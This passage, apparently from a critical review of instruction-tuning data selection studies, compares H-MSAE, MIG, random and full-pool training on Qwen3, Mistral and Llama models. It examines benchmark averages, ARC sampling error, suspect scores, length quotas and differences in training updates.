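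The judge and the overall average are the same as in the MIG study:

| Base model and training set | MMLU | ARC | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, all 939,000 | 61.66 | 76.27 | 2.36 | 5.70 | 44.68 |
| Random 50,000 | 59.11 | 73.56 | 1.61 | 5.66 | 43.33 |
| MIG, 50,000 | 61.49 | 72.20 | 2.98 | 6.39 | 45.32 |
| H-MSAE, 50,000 | 62.30 | 73.22 | 3.35 | 6.38 | 46.31 |
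| Qwen3-4B, all 939,000 | 72.46 | 88.47 | 4.60 | 7.10 | 57.15 |
| Random 50,000 | 71.68 | 86.44 | 3.85 | 7.10 | 55.54 |
| MIG, 50,000 | 72.75 | 81.02 | 7.33 | 7.38 | 57.39 |
| H-MSAE, 50,000 | 73.76 | 82.71 | 7.33 | 7.22 | 58.18 |
| Qwen3-8B, all 939,000 | 77.94 | 90.85 | 6.83 | 5.87 | 56.51 |
| Random 50,000 | 66.74 | 91.53 | 5.59 | 7.41 | 57.33 |
| MIG, 50,000 | 77.53 | 92.88 | 8.57 | 7.25 | 60.63 |
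| H-MSAE, 50,000 | 78.01 | 93.22 | 12.42 | 7.55 | 61.61 |

H-MSAE has a higher overall average than the full pool at every model size, and almost all of its lead comes from the three chat tests. It leads on those by 3.1 points at 1.7B, 2.7 at 4B and 10.0 at 8B. On the six automatically scored tests, the two averages differ by at most 0.6 points.

The 4B results on the four benchmarks are mixed. H-MSAE leads the full pool by 1.3 points on MMLU, slightly more than sampling error, and wins 59 AlpacaEval comparisons to the full pool's 37. It trails by 5.8 points on ARC, and the MT-Bench scores are practically the same. WildBench, the third chat test, accounts for 0.7 points of H-MSAE's 1.0-point overall lead. The average over the four benchmarks alone, with MT-Bench multiplied by ten, is 59.1 for the full pool and 59.0 for H-MSAE.

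Not every selection method beats random selection on this pool. At 4B, DEITA averages 55.2, slightly below the random subset's 55.5, and the compression method ZIP does worse than random at all three sizes. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* reports preliminary experiments that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 40,000 Tülu 3 examples, with three repeats. Its proposed method, developed on larger models, did not work well at 7B.

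### How far single scores decide the result

As in the comparison with DEITA's 6,000 examples, the ARC scores in both studies come from only 295 questions. A score of 82.71%, for example, is 244 correct answers. Neither study names its question set, but *Differentiating Choices via Commonality for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) lists an ARC-Challenge development set of 295 four-option questions. Clark and colleagues' original development set has 299 questions, a few of which have three or five options.

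Each of the 295 questions is worth 0.34 points, and a score near 75% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the difference between two such scores is uncertain by about ±7 points. At 4B, the full pool leads H-MSAE by 5.8 points, or 17 questions, which is barely outside the sampling error at the 4B models' level of accuracy. At 1.7B and 8B, the two are nine and seven questions apart, well within sampling error.

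Some scores in the table also look wrong. The full-pool 8B model scores 5.87 on MT-Bench, while the full-pool 4B model scores 7.10. On the other chat tests, the 8B model scores higher on AlpacaEval and about the same on WildBench. The random subset's MMLU score at 8B is 66.74, almost five points below its score at 4B, while every other 50,000-example subset scores between 77.5 and 78.3 at 8B. Its GSM8K score also falls, from 83.5 at 4B to 70.4 at 8B. A failed training or evaluation run is a more likely explanation than a real effect of the data.

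Such values can decide the result because of how Cui and colleagues calculate the overall average:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{sum of six test scores}}{6} + \frac{\text{AlpacaEval} + 10 \times \text{MT-Bench} + (\text{WildBench} + 100)/2}{3}\right]$$

A one-point change on MT-Bench's ten-point scale moves the overall average by 1.67 points, the same as a 20-point change on MMLU. This table shows how the averages change when more plausible scores replace the suspect ones. It includes Mistral-7B, where the model trained on the full pool scored only 35.25 on ARC and the model trained on a random subset scored 75.59.

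| Base model | Scores used | All data | Random | H-MSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | As published | 56.5 | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Full pool's MT-Bench raised to its 4B score | 58.6 | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random subset's MMLU and GSM8K also raised to their 4B scores | 58.6 | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| Mistral-7B | As published | 49.9 | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Full pool's ARC raised to the random subset's score | 53.3 | 49.1 | 51.3 |

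For Qwen3-8B, each correction reverses the order of the random subset and the full pool. H-MSAE stays ahead of both, but its lead over the full pool falls from 5.1 points to 3.0. For Mistral, correcting one ARC score turns H-MSAE's 1.4-point lead over the full pool into a 2.0-point deficit. A score of 35% is not far above guessing, so the model may have given many answers in a form the scoring code couldn't read.

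The two studies can be compared more directly on Llama-3.1-8B, because both report scores for it with the full pool and with 50,000 examples chosen by MIG. Chen and colleagues measured 69.15 on ARC for the full pool and 80.00 for MIG. Cui and colleagues found almost the reverse, 80.68 for the full pool and 69.15 for MIG. Overall, MIG was 1.7 points ahead of the full pool in Chen and colleagues' results and 2.8 points behind in Cui and colleagues', and ARC accounts for 1.9 points of that change. Cui and colleagues suggest that differences in hardware and in how they packed the training text may explain why their scores differ from the original ones.

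H-MSAE also fails to match the full pool on this base model. Its overall average is 51.8, against the full pool's 53.6, and none of the other eight subsets scores higher. As usual, the gap depends on the benchmark. The H-MSAE model wins 111 AlpacaEval comparisons to the full-pool model's 53, and their MMLU scores are a point apart, but the full pool leads by 11 points on GSM8K and by 12 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Across the six automatically scored tests, the random subset has the best average of the nine subsets, at 64.6, but the full pool averages 70.4.

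### Longer examples

Cui and colleagues found that DEITA's quality scorer favours short examples, so they gave H-MSAE length quotas. They divide the pool into 40 equal-sized groups by length and give each group a number of places proportional to its average length. A group with examples twice as long gets twice as many places. A random subset would take about the same number from every group, so H-MSAE's quotas make the examples in its subset longer on average than those in the pool.

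To separate the effect of length from that of selection, they applied the same quotas to random examples and to the examples with the highest quality scores. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B. The three rows with quotas are means over three training seeds, and the other two are single runs.

| Training set | Six scored tests | Three chat tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 939,000 | 77.97 | 36.32 | 57.15 |
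| Random 50,000 | 76.35 | 34.73 | 55.54 |
| Random, with length quotas | 75.06 | 38.22 | 56.64 |
| Best quality scores, with length quotas | 76.41 | 39.86 | 58.14 |
| H-MSAE | 77.62 | 40.11 | 58.86 |

Applying the length quotas to otherwise random examples raised the chat average by 3.5 points, enough to beat the full pool. That gain was about two thirds of H-MSAE's lead over the plain random subset. Choosing by quality provided most of the remaining lead. Covering the autoencoder's features added only 0.25 points on chat, but 1.2 on the other tests.

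Length bias may explain some of the AlpacaEval part of this gain. The study almost certainly used raw win rates, because its AlpacaEval scores all correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 805, which would be very unlikely for length-controlled rates. It doesn't report the trained models' average answer lengths.

Removing parts of H-MSAE gave similar results on Qwen3-1.7B. The full method averaged 46.8 overall, compared with 45.7 without length quotas, 45.4 without quality weights and 45.1 without either. Removing the links between broad and fine features lowered the average to 45.9. When Cui and colleagues varied how strongly the quotas favoured long examples, the chat scores changed but the overall average did not consistently improve, so longer examples seem to help mainly in chat.

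### Repeated runs and unequal training

With three training seeds each, H-MSAE led MIG by an average of 1.1 points on Qwen3-1.7B, 1.6 on Qwen3-4B, 0.6 on Qwen3-8B and 0.9 on Mistral-7B. H-MSAE's own scores had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points on Qwen3 and 0.65 on Mistral. The single Mistral run had shown a lead of only 0.07 points, so one run can understate the average lead by about 0.8 points.

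Cui and colleagues report no repeat runs for the full pool or for plain random selection, which produced the strangest scores. If full-pool runs vary about as much as H-MSAE's, its lead of 1.6 to 1.7 points at the two smaller Qwen3 sizes is too large to be seed noise. The repeats probably also understate the uncertainty about H-MSAE. Its greedy program considers only a random sample of candidates at each step, so it could choose different examples each time, but the repeats changed only the training seed.

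In both studies, the full-pool and subset runs had different numbers of updates. Chen and colleagues trained on 50,000 examples for three epochs in batches of 128, which is about 1,170 updates. A single pass over the full pool at that batch size takes about 7,340 updates. Cui and colleagues used three epochs and packed several short examples into each training sequence, so the number of updates depends on the amount of text. The full pool has 19 times as many examples as the subset, but H-MSAE picks long examples, so the full-pool run probably had somewhat fewer than 19 times as many updates.

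They ran one comparison with equal amounts of training text, between H-MSAE and MIG on Qwen3-4B. H-MSAE's lead fell from 1.6 points to 1.1 when MIG's model was given as many answer tokens as H-MSAE's. They did no similar run for the full pool, so it is unclear whether the full-pool models scored lower in chat because of the additional examples or the longer training.

Adding more selected examples helped only up to a point. Cui and colleagues tested sets of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 selected examples on Qwen3-1.7B. H-MSAE beat MIG and random selection at each size. Its average score rose substantially up to 50,000 examples, then largely levelled off. Chen and colleagues saw a similar curve on Llama-3.1-8B, where the model trained on 20,000 MIG-selected examples already averaged 53.7, about the same as the official model.

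Despite this levelling-off, the remaining examples may still help some base models. The H-MSAE curve comes from the smallest Qwen3 model, which scored lower with the full pool than with the 50,000 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, Cui and colleagues' full-pool model was far ahead on maths, coding and following explicit instructions, so the other 889,000 examples, or the longer training that came with them, improved those skills.
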